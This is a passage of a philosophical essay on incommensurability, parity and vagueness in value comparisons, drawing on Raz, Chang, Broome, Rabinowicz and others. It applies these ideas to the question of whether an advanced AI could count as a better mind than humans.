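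Even if Raz's argument worked, it would not give everyone the same answer. Friendship and money would be incomparable for people who take part in friendship, but might be comparable for people who don't. Chang calls this a "mere shadow" of incomparability as philosophers usually understand it. In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Reiff makes the related argument that people may believe in incommensurability or not, depending on which conception of morality they want to embrace. A successionist could accept either view and decline to take part.

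Raz can still say that a person who would sell a friend for a dollar is not capable of friendship, and Chang finds that plausible. But Raz cannot establish from people's refusals that friendship and money are incommensurable. The example of the lawyer and the clarinettist is unaffected, because nobody in it refuses to exchange anything. If people refused to give up human friendship or art for any amount of machine calculation, this would show how highly they valued friendship or art, but it would not rule out a correct weighting that favours AI.

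### Good of its kind

In *The Practice of Value*, his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, Raz (2001) suggests another reason why some things can't be ranked against each other. He argues that people usually identify what kind of thing something is, then judge it by the standards of that kind. For example, an evening may be well spent because the party was good as a party. One church may be an outstanding Byzantine church and another a very good Decorative Gothic one, though the features that make the first good would make the second bad.

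Raz thinks that a good example of a worthwhile kind is good without qualification, and that its kind explains why. These judgements are therefore not merely relative, and we can call both churches good without contradiction. But he adds in a note that critics cannot always rank works from different genres, because such works are quite often "of incommensurate value".

His account of genres helps explain this. Each kind combines more general values in its own way. A romantic comedy and a domestic drama might both be optimistic, well plotted and generous about people, but combine those qualities differently. An opera succeeds partly by making words and music enrich each other, which a string quartet cannot do because it has no words. Pratt's weights for rock would not help critics compare a rock song with a novel.

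These standards depend on social practices. Under Raz's special social dependence thesis, some values exist only if practices sustain them or once did. People sustain a value when they behave roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they openly believe that what they are doing is worthwhile. They need not understand the value correctly. Raz finds it odd to suppose that when Haydn transformed the string quartet he discovered an excellence that had existed all along.

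Raz holds that a practice is necessary for values of this sort but not sufficient, because people can build practices around worthless or evil things. He therefore rejects the view that whatever a society admires is good. A value also outlasts the practice that created it. The excellences of Greek tragedy still exist, although its practices died out long ago. Once such a value exists, it applies everywhere, including in societies that have never heard of it.

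A practice's standards can also be partly open. Two readers might agree that imagination makes a novel better but disagree about how much it matters. Raz thinks that both can sometimes be right, just as two pianists can give very different and equally good interpretations of a Schubert sonata. He still thinks that some comparisons have a definite answer, and that we know, for example, that Tolstoy was a better novelist than Elizabeth Gaskell.

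### Whose standards apply to a machine's proof?

Raz does not discuss machines in these lectures, but we can extend his account to them. A sonata can be good by the standards for sonatas and a novel by the standards for novels, and neither is a failed attempt at the other. But the maker of a work does not determine its kind, so human and machine proofs need not differ in kind as sonatas and novels do. If a machine proves a conjecture that mathematicians posed, using definitions that they wrote, its proof belongs to a kind that human practices created. Mathematicians can judge it by whether it is valid, explains why the theorem is true and uses methods that are useful elsewhere. By those standards it might be better than any human proof of the same theorem, and mathematicians could not then defend the human proofs by saying that they belong to a different kind.

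Suppose the machine's proof has ten million steps, so software can check it but no person can follow it. It is excellent for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true but poor for someone who wants to understand why, and both of these standards are human. Mathematicians who disagree about which matters more may be like Raz's two readers, in that their shared practice supports either view.

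The proof can be excellent by a machine's own standards only if such standards exist. On Raz's account, an excellence peculiar to a new kind of proof would need a practice to sustain it, and merely producing long proofs is not such a practice unless somebody believes it is worthwhile. Human mathematicians could supply the practice by coming to admire such proofs for qualities that shorter ones lack. Machines might also supply it among themselves if they became what Raz calls valuers, beings that can appreciate values and respond to them. He holds that values have no point unless some valuer can appreciate them, but he does not say that the valuer has to be human.

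A machine's proof might also fall between kinds. Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* is not quite a novel and not quite a documentary, and Raz says we appreciate it by the standards of both, asking whether each departure from them adds to the book or detracts from it. Mathematicians could treat a ten-million-step proof similarly. The proof is valid, but a person can't follow it, and they could ask whether anything made this departure worthwhile, such as the theorem having no shorter proof.

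Raz's theory applies more naturally to what minds do and make, such as proofs, than to minds themselves. Novels, friendships and careers all belong to kinds with standards of success, but it is not obvious that "human mind" and "machine mind" are kinds in this sense. Raz also says that the value of people and other valuers does not depend on social practices, so a defender of humanity cannot use his theory to argue that the worth of human beings depends on human customs.

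Raz thinks valuers are special because they can engage with values. A successionist might turn this into a single standard for all minds, on which the better mind engages with more values or does so more fully. Raz does not rank valuers in this way. Anyone who did would have to weigh the ability to appreciate a long proof against the ability to be a friend, which is the trade-off the standard was supposed to settle.

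### Standards wider than a kind

We cannot rank a sonata and a novel as sonatas, because the novel isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such pairs noncomparable and gives the example of comparing the number four with the colour blue for tastiness. The problem disappears once we choose a consideration that applies to both things, so it is not incommensurability. As works of art, the sonata and the novel might be incommensurable, or one might be better. Likewise, we may still be able to compare a machine with a person as a mind, even though we cannot judge it as a human friend.

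Belonging to different kinds can therefore explain why a ranking is missing, but it does not prove that no wider standard exists. Raz leaves this open in a note, where he says that when we call works of different genres good without qualification, we meet one necessary precondition for comparing them. The general values that genres combine could also supply part of a wider standard, since a sonata and a novel can both be beautiful. Raz would reply that beauty and other general values do not capture everything good about either work.

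The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a reason to doubt that wider standards always exist. She argues that if comparing two goods overall would serve no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is better. Ranking every work of art ever made would be foolish and boring, so on her view no such ranking is correct. Chang replies that almost any comparison could be useful to someone. A charity choosing between funding a Bach concerto on original instruments and a temporary display of a Picasso nude would have good reason to ask which has more aesthetic merit. But even if the charity has a reason to ask, there may still be no correct answer.

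Chang has also argued that we can always name a covering consideration for a choice. For the lawyer and the clarinettist it might be "goodness of career", which is just a list of the relevant respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the possible response that such a list need not be a common measure, because a gain in one respect may not cancel a loss in another. "Excellence as a mind" could be a list of this sort, but the fact that human and machine excellences belong to different kinds does not show that the respects on the list have no correct weights.

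Under Raz's test, a person and a machine are not equally good minds if neither is better and a slight improvement to the machine still does not make it the better one. The test would not persuade Faggella, who would reject the assumption that neither is better.

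## Chang on parity, a fourth way for two things to compare

Once Raz has shown that neither of two careers is better and that they are not equal, he calls them incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, thinks this does not follow, because the careers may still be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity.

Chang argues that whether there is a fourth relation is a real question, which we can't settle by defining "comparable" to mean that one thing is better or the two are equal. She imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse", and who therefore call two equally good things incomparable. They have clearly overlooked something, so our grasp of comparability can't come from a fixed list of relations. She explains it by separating positive relations, such as "at least as good as", which describe how two things stand to each other, from negative ones, such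 as "not worse than", which describe only how they do not. Two things are comparable if any positive relation of value holds between them, and this leaves open whether there are three basic positive relations or four.

### The small-improvement argument

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang gives a general version of the reasoning behind Raz's test. Let A and B be any two items, and let A+ be a slightly better version of A. All comparisons are with respect to V, the covering consideration.

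1. Neither A nor B is the better of the two.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. Even so, A+ does not beat B.
4. It follows that A and B cannot be equally good.
5. None of the three usual relations therefore holds between A and B.

Step 4 relies on a principle Chang calls the Substitutability of Equality. If two items are equally good with respect to V, either can replace the other in any comparison with respect to V. If A and B were equally good, we could replace A with B in premise 2 and conclude that A+ is better than B. But that contradicts premise 3.

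Chang's example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where V is how good each tastes to you right now. You try both and find neither better. Then you add whipped cream to the pie. The pie improves, but you still don't find it better than the sorbet, so the original pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. Chang uses taste because you have a special authority over what tastes better to you. Nobody has that authority over which career or which mind is better, so premises 1 and 3 are harder to be sure of in those cases.

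V must also stay the same throughout. If someone hides a banknote in a novel, the book becomes a better purchase but not a better novel. Premise 2 would then be true if V is value for money, but false if V is literary merit.

Chang also has an abstract version, which does not rely on judging any particular pair. Suppose a legal career would be worse than a philosophical one if it paid very little and better if it paid a fortune. Now suppose the legal salary rises a dollar at a time. If a single dollar can never take the legal career from worse to better, then at some salary it is neither. If it were exactly as good as the philosophical career at that salary, fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then take it from worse to better, contradicting the assumption, so the two careers are not equal at that salary either.

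This abstract version of the argument matters for minds because it doesn't assume premise 1, which a successionist will reject if A is an advanced AI and B is a human. Imagine a line of machines that starts with a pocket calculator and improves in tiny steps until it reaches a mind better than any human's. If no tiny step can turn a mind worse than a human's into a better one, some machines on the line are neither better than, worse than nor equal to a human. Faggella could accept all of this, because the argument doesn't show how much of the line those machines take up, and his worthy successor might lie beyond them.

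### The chaining argument

Chang first argues that in some pairs neither item is better and the two are not equal. She then tries to show that some of these pairs are still comparable. Her main example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She supposes that neither is more creative and that they are not equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with one who is exactly like Michelangelo except that he is slightly worse in one respect of creativity. Each sculptor after him is slightly worse than the last, down to Talentlessi, who is very bad.

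Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang calls an outstanding bearer of a value "notable" and a very poor one "nominal", and she thinks we can almost always compare a notable bearer with a nominal one, even across different fields. If composers and sculptors were incomparable just because they are creative in different ways, we could not rank Mozart above Talentlessi.

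According to what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he is also comparable with the slightly better sculptor next in line, with the one after that, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but none of the three usual relations holds between them, a fourth one must.

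Chang relies only on the claim that each small step preserves comparability with Mozart. She does not assume that if A is comparable with B and B with C, then A must be comparable with C. With that assumption, she could have inferred directly that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, because both are comparable with Talentlessi.

Each step must be small and change the item in only one respect. Chang considers a legal career whose salary rises gradually from $82,000 to $515,600. Somewhere along the way the lawyer joins the upper class, which may add a consideration that the lower-paid careers lacked. If so, the careers differ in more than salary. She thinks we can sometimes repair the series by giving the earlier careers a little of the new value. We can also run two chains at once, improving one item while worsening the other until they are clearly comparable.

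The principle has a larger exception, which Chang accepts. Some economists have held that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's. They could still say that one state of affairs is better than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose your well-being is 10 and mine is 9 in the first state, while yours is 9 and mine is 10 in the second. On this rule the states are incomparable. If your well-being in the second state rises to 10, that state becomes better than the first. A small change in a single respect has made the states comparable, and reversing it would make them incomparable again. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases in which we can balance one respect against another, and allows that things may be incomparable when we cannot.

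### A difference that favours neither side

The chaining argument is meant to show that a fourth relation exists, but we learn little from it about what that relation is like. In *Hard Choices*, Chang explains it through differences in value. A difference has a size, which may be zero, and it can also have a bias, meaning that it favours one side. If A is better or worse than B, the difference favours the better one and its size is more than zero. If A and B are equally good, the difference favours neither and its size is zero. If they are on a par, it favours neither but its size is more than zero. Incomparable things have no difference in value, not even one of size zero.

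Chang explains how a difference can have size yet favour neither thing by appealing to the fact that values have qualities as well as quantities. The sorbet is tart and refreshing, while the pie is sweet and comforting. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie, but a proper bowl of sorbet and an ordinary slice are "in the same neighborhood" of tastiness. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero, but the difference between the sorbet and the pie need not be, because the pleasures are so unlike. Similarly, two essays can both deserve a B, one for its originality and the other for its careful argument. On her account, two things are on a par if they are very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood overall.

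Chang had earlier compared such a difference to the distance between two cities. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, which doesn't rank either city above the other. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that a distance belongs to a pair of cities, so neither city can have more of it than the other, whereas one thing can have more value than another. We could compare how far north the cities are, but then one would rank above the other. Carlson thinks that if Chang means the sorbet and the pie differ in the quality of their value and not in how much they have, she may have described incomparability rather than parity.

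Her later account partly answers him, because it makes the quality of a pleasure part of what we compare. She says that quality and quantity together determine how much overall pleasure each dessert gives, but she gives no rule for combining the two and admits that her conditions for parity are not precise. The account makes parity easier to imagine, but it gives people who doubt parity little reason to believe in it.

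Carlson defines parity using only "better than". He calls C almost better than B if C is not better than B, but either everything better than C is better than B, or C is better than everything that B is better than. A and B are on a par if neither is better and some third thing is better than one of them and almost better than the other. They are also on a par if one of them is better than some third thing and the other is almost better than it. This definition avoids talk of differences without bias. But Carlson relies on the chaining argument to show that things related in this way are comparable, so his definition cannot replace that argument. He also does not claim that parity exists.

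Parity has different logical properties from the usual three relations. If A is on a par with B, B is on a par with A, but nothing is on a par with itself. If A is on a par with B, and B is on a par with C, A may not be on a par with C. For example, pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie.

These properties also mean that reaching parity with humans would not be enough for a machine to dominate them. Suppose a machine is on a par with a human in art, friendship and embodied skill, and better in cognition. It is not worse in any respect, but dominance requires it to be at least as good in every respect, and being on a par does not meet that requirement. Chang points out that we cannot even infer that something is better overall from its being better in one respect and on a par in the others.

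### A machine's proof and a dancer's work

Chang's work on AI, from 2025 and 2026, concerns how machines should handle hard choices and does not rank human and machine minds. We can still try applying her arguments about parity to what these minds produce. Suppose a machine proves a famous conjecture using a surprising idea, and we compare the proof with the work of a great dancer. Suppose also that the covering consideration is creativity and that neither is more creative than the other.

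Replacing one routine calculation in the proof with a cleverer step would make the proof a little more creative, but it would be odd if that one step made it more creative than the dancer's work. If it does not, the original proof and the dancer's work were not equally creative.

To build the chain, we replace the proof's new ideas with standard techniques, one at a time, and make the theorem easier whenever those techniques can't prove it. The chain ends with a textbook exercise. The dance is clearly more creative than that exercise, so the two are comparable. If each small change preserves comparability, the machine's original proof is also comparable with the dance, and they are on a par. We could also weaken the dance until it was a stiff copy of somebody else's routine. The machine's proof would then be more creative, even though a human made the dance.

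Changing the covering consideration changes the verdict. As a contribution to mathematics, the proof is better, so premise 1 is false and the small-improvement argument doesn't apply. The proof can't be judged as expressive movement at all, because it isn't movement. If we compare only originality, the proof may again be better, provided the dancer was great at performing other people's choreography.

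People can disagree even about what "creativity" means. Some may think that a work is creative only if its maker meant something by it. If the machine has no intentions, they would call its proof a nominal example of creativity at best, however surprising the idea, and would rank the dance higher. Others care only about how new and valuable the result is. The two groups have to agree on what they are comparing before they can argue about parity. And if the proof and the dance are on a par in creativity, the minds behind them may still not be on a par as minds, because excellence as a mind includes much more than creativity.

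### Does the chain establish comparability?

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares the chaining argument with the sorites, a fallacy named after the Greek word for a heap. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound will not make a person rich if she isn't already. Applying this step 999,999 times leads to the false conclusion that someone with a million pounds is not rich. Each step seems harmless because "rich" is vague, and there is no exact sum at which a person becomes rich.

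Chang anticipates this worry and points out that some good arguments have the same form, such as the proof that we can reach every natural number from 0 by adding 1. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because things cannot be more or less comparable, though she is not certain that this settles it. Her main defence is that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative than".

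Elson replies that the boundary of comparability could be vague even if Chang is right that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they are not equally creative. The two may be incomparable, while for some sculptors further down the sequence it is unclear whether they are worse than Mozart or incomparable with him. We would then expect small steps to seem unable to destroy comparability, just as one more pound seems unable to make anyone rich. Chang's principle would appeal to us because of this vagueness, so its appeal would be no evidence that it is true.

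Suppose instead that the boundary is sharp, so that one particular small improvement makes a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. Under Chang's principle, no such improvement exists, so the principle alone rules out a sharp boundary and the long chain of sculptors adds nothing. Elson concludes that the chaining argument will persuade only people who have already rejected both kinds of boundary.

He does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the argument is definitely a sorites. The argument about wealth must have gone wrong somewhere, because everyone knows that a person with a million pounds is rich, but nobody can say with the same confidence that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Chang's conclusion could therefore still be true, but her principle still lacks support.

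Andersson makes a related complaint in *Parity and Comparability* (2016). He argues that Chang may beg the question by assuming the principle, and that the principle leaves very little room for incomparability. Almost anything has a terrible counterpart that we can compare with a superb example of something else. If small improvements to the terrible counterpart always preserve comparability, then almost nothing is incomparable. People who believe in widespread incomparability have no reason to grant such a strong premise. Chang can reply that her principle applies only where we can balance the respects against one another, but then she has to show that we can do so in the case at hand.

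Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, shows why this matters with an example in which careers are scored for salary and working environment. Career A scores 10 and 5, B scores 5 and 10, and C scores 1 and 5, so C is worse than B in both respects. C's salary then rises one point at a time until C matches A. As long as C's salary is no higher than 5, B is at least as good in both respects, and comparing them requires no trade-off. Above 5, C has the better salary but B still has the better environment, so comparing them means weighing one against the other. A person who thinks such trade-offs are impossible can accept every comparison up to that point and reject the later ones.

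The chain could instead start from a career that is already better than B in one respect. Suppose C scores 6 for salary and 5 for environment. Boot notes that anyone who calls C worse than B because it gains one point and loses five has already weighed salary against environment. If C paid only a few cents more, we could ignore the extra money, but we cannot ignore a large difference in salary further up the chain. And even if a modest raise is clearly too small to make up for a much worse environment, either choice might still be rationally permissible once the salary becomes very high, which several philosophers take as a sign of incomparability.

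Boot also suspects that Talentlessi is worse than Mozart in every relevant respect, in which case we learn little about trade-offs from ranking them. Chang could change the example so that Talentlessi is more original than Mozart but so incompetent that hardly any of his ideas succeed. Most people would still call Mozart more creative, and to do so they must weigh originality against skill. This suggests that some weighing is possible, but it does not show that weighing remains possible when both sides are outstanding, which is the case Chang needs.

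The same difficulty arises when we compare the proof with the dance. A textbook exercise is probably less creative than a great dance in every respect, so we can rank them without weighing new mathematical ideas against expressive power. Once the proof is brilliant, we have to weigh them. The small-improvement argument may still show that the proof and the dance are not equal, but the chain gives weaker support for calling them comparable.

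### Parity and choice

Boot also argues that parity would change nothing about what people should choose. Whether two options are on a par or incomparable in Raz's sense, a person can rationally choose either but cannot treat them as interchangeable. Reasons don't settle the choice, so it depends on the person's will.

In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), Chang looks for the practical difference parity makes in a series of choices. Someone who keeps swapping equally good options never loses anything. Swapping options on a par can lead to a loss, as it did for the lawyer who took up the clarinet and then returned to a worse legal job. Whether a swap is permissible therefore depends on earlier choices. Boot answers that incomparable options can lead to the same loss and call for the same care. Chang accepts that they can lead to the same loss, but distinguishes between a loss that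 results from following reason's answers and one that occurs because reason has no answer. Boot doubts that this distinction matters to someone who has to choose.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that a person choosing between options on a par can still choose as a rational agent, for example by committing to one, while someone facing incomparable options can only "plump" for one, without reasons to guide her. Boot had already considered an earlier form of the idea that the will can create reasons, and concluded that Raz could say all of it about choices between incomparable options.

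Boot's argument does not help a successionist who claims that AI is the better mind, because step 4 of the reply holds whether human and machine minds are incomparable or on a par. The objections to the chain also damage the reply less than they damage Chang's argument, since the reply requires only that AI not rank above human minds.

### Permissible preferences

The philosopher Joshua Gert suggested explaining parity through preferences. On his view, roughly, one thing is better than another if it would be a mistake not to choose it. He represented each item's value as an interval made up of the strengths of preference a rational person might have for it. One item is better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's.

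Chang shows that this rule does not allow small improvements. Suppose A's interval runs from 2 to 6 and B's from 3 to 5. They overlap, so neither item is better. An improved version of A is better than A only if its interval starts above 6. That interval would also lie entirely above B's, so any improvement to A makes it better than B.

She then considers a more permissive rule, under which one item is better if neither end of its interval is lower and at least one end is higher. Two items are on a par when one interval lies strictly inside the other. A can now improve slightly, to an interval from 2.5 to 6.5, without becoming better than B. But if three items are all on a par, their intervals must be nested, so anything better than the items with the widest and narrowest intervals is also better than the one in between. Chang doubts that this always holds. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple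 juice are on a par in taste. A mixture of any two might taste better than either ingredient but not better than the third juice. No assignment of intervals under this rule can represent that.

In *Value relations* (2008), Wlodek Rabinowicz keeps Gert's idea that value depends on which preferences are permissible but replaces the intervals with whole preference orderings. X is better than Y if every permissible ordering puts X above Y, and they are equally good if every permissible ordering is indifferent between them. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer X and permissible to prefer Y. They are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves the pair unranked.

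The model can represent the juice example. Suppose three people each have a different favourite juice. Each ranks the two mixtures containing the favourite first, then the favourite on its own, then the remaining mixture, and the other two juices last. All three rank every mixture above both of its ingredients. But the person whose favourite is pineapple ranks it above the mixture of apple and orange, while the other two people rank it below, and the same pattern holds for the other two juices. If all three orderings are permissible, each mixture is better than its ingredients and on a par with the third juice.

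The model also allows relations that Chang's list leaves out. A person comparing X and Y can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent or have no ranking. At least one of these four attitudes must be permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes. One combination makes X better, one makes Y better, one makes them equal and one makes them incomparable. Four count as parity, because both preferences are permissible, whether or not either of the other two attitudes is. The remaining seven fit none of these descriptions, such as when it is permissible to prefer X or to be indifferent, but not to prefer Y.

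We can now state exactly what it would take for AI to be the better mind. Let K be the set of permissible preference orderings of minds with respect to excellence as a mind. Then:

AI is better than humanity if and only if every ordering in K ranks AI above humanity.

AI is not better if at least one ordering in K ranks humanity higher, ranks the two equally or leaves them unranked. Parity requires more: one ordering in K must rank AI higher and another must rank humanity higher. A defender of step 4 therefore does not have to prove parity. But a single ordering in K that ranks AI higher would likewise show that humans are not better.

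This condition is slightly stricter than Sen's method, which allows a tie on some admissible weightings. In the invented scores, the human and the machine tie when cognition has 0.375 of the weight. If the admissible weights for cognition ran from 0.375 to 0.6 inclusive, Sen's method would rank the machine higher. Rabinowicz's model would not rank it higher if K contained the corresponding preferences, because one of them would be indifference between the two.

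In *Value Relations Revisited*, Rabinowicz later accepted that his model was open to several objections and tried to meet them by changing the notion of preference, so that it is no longer an attitude towards a pair of items. Neither the original model nor the condition above determines which preferences belong in K. A successionist has to argue that preferring the human mind, or even being indifferent, is always a mistake.

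To count in K, a preference for human minds must be a reasonable response to what is excellent about them, and someone who isn't human must be able to share it without making a mistake. A defender of humanity therefore needs to show more than that many people prefer human minds. A father may properly treasure his daughter's drawing above a Rembrandt, but that doesn't put the two on a par as art. Preferring humans because one is human might likewise be permissible without counting in K.

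## Whether hard comparisons are only vague, or only hard to know

Raz, Chang and Rabinowicz think that sometimes neither of two things is better and the two are not equally good either. Many philosophers doubt this. Some think that "better" is vague and that hard comparisons are borderline cases. Others think that one thing is better, or the two are exactly equal, and people can't tell which. A third group argues that the logic of comparative words rules out any fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good.

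Carlson (2003) asks in *John Broomes argument mot ojämförbara värden* whether Cantor's diagonal proof, which shows that some infinite collections are larger than others, is more or less impressive than St Peter's Basilica. The question is hard to answer, and a slightly grander dome would not make it easier. But not knowing what to answer is different from knowing that every answer is false.

### Broome's standard configuration

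John Broome, a moral philosopher at Oxford, studies such comparisons with what he calls a standard configuration. He fixes one item and compares it with a series of others, each slightly better than the last. The fixed item is better than those at the bottom of the series and worse than those at the top. In between there may be a zone where we hesitate to call either better. At most one item in the zone can be exactly as good as the fixed one, because two such items would be equally good, and no two items in the series are.

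We can build a configuration from the invented scores by keeping the human's scores fixed and raising the machine's score for friendship from 0 to 10 while its other scores stay the same. Cognition may have anything from 0.2 to 0.4 of the total weight, and the other three respects share the rest equally. If the machine scores below 2 for friendship, the human leads on every weighting. If it scores above 8.25, the machine leads on every weighting. Between 2 and 8.25, which of them leads depends on the weighting.

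Raz would say that throughout this zone it is false that either is better. On a view like Broome's, each weighting is one way of making "better" precise, and the meaning of the word doesn't settle which to use, so "the machine is better" is neither true nor false. But on every weighting, either one is better or the two are equal, so it is still true that one of these holds, though there is no fact about which.

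Broome also argues that if "better" is vague at all, the zone contains no incomparable items. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The principle has some appeal because a judge who had to give a prize to the better of the two would clearly have to give it to x, which seems to suggest that x is better.

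Applied to the machines, his argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that for some machine M in the zone, it is false that M is better than the human and false that the human is better than M.
2. "Better" has no sharp edge, so for some machine N above M, it is neither true nor false that N is better than the human.
3. N is better than M. If the human were better than N, the human would be better than M too, which contradicts step 1. So it is false that the human is better than N.
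4. By the collapsing principle, N is better than the human, which contradicts step 2.

If step 1 is right, the zone must have sharp edges, and some tiny improvement in friendship would take a machine straight from "not better" to "better". Broome thinks "better" is vague, so he rejects step 1 and concludes that the zone contains only borderline cases. The argument works equally well against parity. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang accepts that if the argument succeeds, both her account and Rabinowicz's are mistaken.

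Most criticism has concerned the collapsing principle, which Carlson (2004) calls dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*. In one of his examples, two alarm clocks differ only in that one is waterproof. Since alarm clocks rarely get wet, it may be indeterminate whether being waterproof makes a clock better, but it certainly doesn't make it worse. The collapsing principle then implies that the waterproof clock is definitely better, although the example was meant to leave this open. Broome answers that it cannot be indeterminate whether a feature adds to a thing's value.

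That answer does not help with a counterexample about weight from *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022). Suppose sculptors are soldering a 5-kilogram bronze crown onto a 500-kilogram bronze statue, and it is now indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier. So, by the collapsing principle, the statue is heavier than 500 kilograms. The same reasoning makes it lighter than 505 kilograms. But the statue includes either the whole crown or none of it, so it cannot weigh anything between those weights.

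Chang objects, on different grounds, that Broome assumes we can always arrange the things we are comparing, such as careers, in a line of small improvements. Sometimes a small change that is good in itself makes the whole worse, as when a speaker adds a good joke to a funeral address. Chang's own chaining argument uses a similar line, but she needs one for only a single hard case, and she thinks Broome needs one for every hard case.

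Broome has therefore not shown that vagueness excludes incomparability. But hard comparisons could still be vague, and people who think so can defend that view without the collapsing principle.

### Settling a comparison by stipulation

Chang has two arguments against treating hard comparisons as vague. The first is that stipulation can settle a vague case but not a hard comparison. Suppose it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald. Someone making a list of bald actors can decide that he counts, and no question about his baldness remains. But someone torn between investment banking and interior design can't find out which career is better by deciding to call banking better. How the two careers compare is still an open question, which Chang calls "resolutional remainder".

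Chang also gives a legal example, in which statistical evidence suggests that John committed a tort (a civil wrong) and individual evidence suggests that he did not. If a judge declared the statistical evidence stronger, that would not settle whether it was. She extends the argument from vagueness in words to vagueness in the world, such as whether a water droplet at the edge of a cloud is part of the cloud. She quotes R. J. Williams, one of the main defenders of this sort of vagueness, who thinks people resolve such cases "randomly and groundlessly".

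Her argument fits the comparison of minds well. Suppose a committee decided that cognition has exactly 0.4 of the weight. A machine that scored 3 for friendship would then count as better than the human. People who thought friendship deserved more weight would still disagree, and telling them how the committee had decided to use the word "better" would not answer their objection.

But some plainly vague words leave the same remainder. "Good career" is vague, since no single cent of salary turns a career that isn't good into a good one. If a careers adviser stipulates that a borderline career counts as good, her client may still wonder whether it is. Dorr and colleagues argue for this with two series of careers in different fields, each improving gradually. Someone who thinks that neighbouring careers in the two series are neither better nor worse than each other will also hesitate to say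 that one is good and its neighbour is not. But if we deny for every pair of neighbours that one is good and the other is not, it follows that the best career is good only if the worst one is. Some of the denials must therefore be mistaken, which is typical of vagueness. Dorr and colleagues see no reason to think that stipulation settles where "good" begins any better than it settles the comparisons.

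In a related argument, Elson claims that our uncertainty about how to trade respects off against one another is some evidence of vagueness. Chang replies that working out such trade-offs is an ordinary part of moral theory, and that egalitarians and libertarians who weigh the components of justice differently are not just offering two ways of sharpening the word "just". This seems right, but a word can be vague and still worth arguing about. The remainder shows that hard comparisons are more than verbal questions, but a defender of vagueness can accept that.

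Chang's second argument concerns series of choices, such as those of the lawyer who took up the clarinet and later went back to a worse legal job. If "better" is merely vague, any way of making it precise rules out at least one of her moves. For each move to be to something at least as good, the clarinet would have to be at least as good as the first legal job, and the worse job at least as good as the clarinet. The worse job would then be at least as good as the first, which it isn't. Chang thinks that hard cases rationally permit people to change direction in this way, and that this may be part of their point. Someone who thinks the lawyer should have stuck to one standard will not see this as an objection to the vagueness view.

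Dorr and colleagues find further evidence for vagueness in how philosophers describe hard cases. Derek Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about some comparisons of pain. Sen wrote that we may not be able to decide which of two distributions is more unequal, and the economist John Maynard Keynes that there is no answer to which of three generalisations is most probable. Philosophers rarely say outright that neither thing is better and that the two are not equal. Dorr and colleagues think that when people do say this, "not" often means "not definitely". They compare such remarks with the claim that George Costanza, from the sitcom *Seinfeld*, is not bald but not not bald either. This is a contradiction if taken literally, but it is a natural way to describe a borderline case.

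Chang disagrees about what hard cases are like. She finds it determinate that neither career is better, whereas in a borderline case she would feel some inclination to call one better. Neither side can easily prove the other wrong, and people's impressions may differ from one case to another.

### One is better, but nobody can tell which

Donald Regan holds that of any two well-specified things, one is better or they are exactly equal, though we may be unable to tell which. Dorr and colleagues say he argues from the requirements of practical reason and is concerned with "good" in the philosopher G. E. Moore's sense, a single property that nobody can define. The things compared must be well specified because "a career in law" covers both miserable and splendid careers. Some hesitation between careers in law and music may disappear once we know the details.

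One argument from practical reason starts with a woman who chooses law over the clarinet. She can give reasons for choosing law, but unless law is at least as good as music, it is hard to see how those reasons explain why she did not choose music. Raz would answer that her reasons make each career a sensible choice and that her will decides between them. Someone who agrees with Regan will find this unsatisfying, because it leaves part of a rational choice unexplained by reasons.

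The small-improvement argument is weaker if we may simply not know which of two things is better. If you look at two jars that each hold about a thousand sweets, you may be unable to tell which holds more. You may still be unable to tell after somebody adds one sweet to the left-hand jar, but nobody would infer that the numbers were incomparable. If you had said at the start that neither jar held more, you would have gone beyond your evidence. Regan could say that someone who judges that neither the proof nor the basilica is more impressive has also gone beyond their evidence.

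With the jars, however, we know how to find out. Andersson and Herlitz consider whether music is a higher art than sculpture, and whether Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France should have joined the Resistance or stayed with his elderly mother. They think that more study or expert advice would not settle either question. This is evidence that the difficulty is not just ignorance, but it is not proof, because there may be truths that nobody can discover. Chang's example of sorbet and pie is harder for Regan. If you have just tasted both and find neither better, he has to say that one tastes better to you or that they are exactly equal, and that you cannot tell which of these is true.

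Small bonuses raise another difficulty. Suppose you think the two jars are equally likely to hold more sweets, and your best estimates for them are the same. If someone then adds a sweet to one jar and you want as many as possible, you should take that jar. By the same reasoning, a person who regards law and music as equally promising should let a ten-dollar bonus decide between them, but few people think it should. Regan could reply that people's estimates of careers are too rough to balance exactly. That is plausible, but then the difficulty lies in the estimates as well as in the unknown facts, and rough estimates may themselves be vague.

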